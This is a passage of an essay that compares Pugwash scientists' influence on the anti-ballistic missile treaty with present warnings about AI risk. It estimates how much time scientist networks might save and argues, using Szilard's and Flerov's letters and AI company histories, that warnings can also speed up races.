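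Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows down. A government that accepts the warning could lengthen these periods by slowing its own companies before it has an agreement with its rival, although the fear of losing the race makes that hard.

### Four premises

The case for relying on networks of researchers to save time has four premises:

1. Governments are slow mainly because their leaders don't know or understand the experts' idea.
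2. A network gets the idea to the right people sooner than they would hear it otherwise.
3. Leaders act on what those people tell them.
4. The time saved is enough to matter.

Ignorance explains perhaps half of the 53 months before the superpowers agreed to talk, and it sometimes meant failing to see why an idea mattered rather than never having heard it. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study, points out that in the early 1960s the Soviet military still planned to strike first if it saw an American attack coming. A military with that plan has little reason to worry that missile defenses reward a first strike. Soviet strategy moved toward deterrence by retaliation during the 1960s, and much of the push came from the military. Soviet leaders therefore had to give up their belief in striking first before the case against missile defenses made sense to them, and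 scientists probably played only a small part in that change.

An older belief may be an obstacle with AI as well. Trump has heard that AI could threaten humanity, but he has also said that whoever wins in AI wins. An official who believes that the winner takes everything will not be moved by hearing about the danger again. He might be moved more by learning that winning is worth less than it seems, or that the rival would accept a limit and could not easily cheat.

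The second premise holds up better for Pugwash than for AI. Soviet scientists could read American articles about missile defense, but these were mostly about American interests. At the conferences, people they had come to trust explained why limits would be good for the Soviet Union, and could try again when the first explanation failed. The case study concludes that the meetings probably changed minds that would not have changed otherwise, though it acknowledges that some Soviet citizens who never attended came to oppose missile defenses on their own. Gell-Mann remembered most of the Soviet delegates at Udaipur as too afraid to speak, so a great deal depended on the few who could. He was modest about his own part, saying only that "somebody" had apparently got the ideas into the Soviet establishment.

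The warning about AI is already public in both countries, so a network mainly adds test results and failures that companies have not published.

It is harder to say whether leaders listen. The Pugwash study treats two explanations of the Soviet decision as about equally likely. In one, Soviet leaders already knew that their defenses wouldn't work and wanted an agreement with Washington, so they would have signed one regardless of the scientists' advice. In the other, they still had hopes for the technology, and the scientists' advice was crucial. Henry Kissinger is a discouraging American example. He attended the Doty group's Moscow meeting in 1967 but still advised Nixon against a complete ban in 1969.

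A rough calculation suggests that these doubts make the expected saving small. Suppose ignorance caused half of the 53 months, a better network than Pugwash could have halved that part (this fraction is a guess), and there was an even chance that leaders' understanding affected the decision. The expected saving is then 53 × ½ × ½ × ½, or about seven months out of a hundred. If the same fractions apply to the seven months of learning in the optimistic AI column, the expected saving is less than one month.

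A few large successes may account for most of the good that unofficial talks do, so averages can mislead. If leaders did need the scientists, a better network might have saved a year or more, and conferences are cheap. The Pugwash study gives this reasoning for examining a famous success. A doctoral student in arms control history objected in the comments that a case chosen for its outcome cannot show what such talks usually achieve. The author agreed, but said the aim was to find out how much they can achieve at best. For AI, the best case might save several years if politics is slow, but only a few months if it is fast.

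### Two warnings that helped start bomb programs

This assumes that learning about a danger makes governments more careful. But when physicists warned their governments about atomic bombs in 1939 and 1942, the governments began trying to build them.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to the United States, feared that Germany would get the bomb first, though it never came close to building one. In the summer of 1939 he drafted much of a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on August 2. The letter warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Roosevelt received it on October 11, and a government committee on uranium met ten days later. That was quick compared with the years officials took over missile defense. But the committee began with a grant of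 only $6,000, and the full American effort began after a British report in 1941 found a bomb feasible.

Szilard had also tried to persuade physicists to stop publishing their work on fission. According to Hatz's summary of a 2015 study by Katja Grace, these efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best but probably contributed to later censorship. By 1942 American and British journals had stopped publishing fission research. Georgy Flerov, a 29-year-old Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed this and guessed the reason. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. The Soviet government ordered the work to resume that September.

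Szilard's attempt to keep a dangerous idea from Germany helped produce the silence that alerted the Soviet Union. Flerov's letter may not have mattered much, though, because Soviet spies had already sent Moscow details of the British report.

The two men's warnings reached governments so easily because they also offered the prospect of a powerful weapon. An official who hears that a rival may soon have such a weapon has reason to hurry, both because the weapon is powerful and because the rival might get it first. Accepting the argument against missile defense meant giving something up, and officials took years to do so.

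### Whether warnings about AI have sped up the race

Warnings about AI have probably had a similar effect on companies. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Yudkowsky has spent more than twenty years warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety went on to found Anthropic, which now makes some of the most capable models. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, but all three companies had founders who took the danger seriously and decided to build the technology themselves.

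It is less clear that warnings have pushed governments into a race. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But its main concern was competition with China, and by then so many people were making money from AI that officials hardly needed safety researchers to tell them AI was important. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in September 2026 at around $65 billion.

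*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published as a warning, predicted that Beijing would start a crash program in mid-2026, merging the country's AI projects and giving heavy priority to acquiring computing power. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that this had not happened, though it added that its writers were not experts on China. If such warnings pushed Beijing into a crash program, as Flerov's letter was meant to push Stalin, some sign of it should have appeared by then.

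The risk remains, because it is hard to describe the danger of AI without also describing what a country could gain from it. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause and governments to negotiate. They also write that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method. An American official could conclude from this that the country needs tighter security and a bigger lead. A Chinese official could conclude that the Americans may be a year from a decisive advantage. If such conclusions brought dangerous AI forward by seven months, that would cancel out the time a better network is expected to save in the missile defense example, and far exceed the expected saving in the optimistic AI case.

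Szilard and Flerov each wrote privately to one government, urging action on a bomb that other countries might build first. The scientists at Udaipur made the same argument to both sides and proposed something the two could do together. That is probably the safer way to give a warning, but it is slower because the people who hear it have to persuade their governments to do less of something instead of more.
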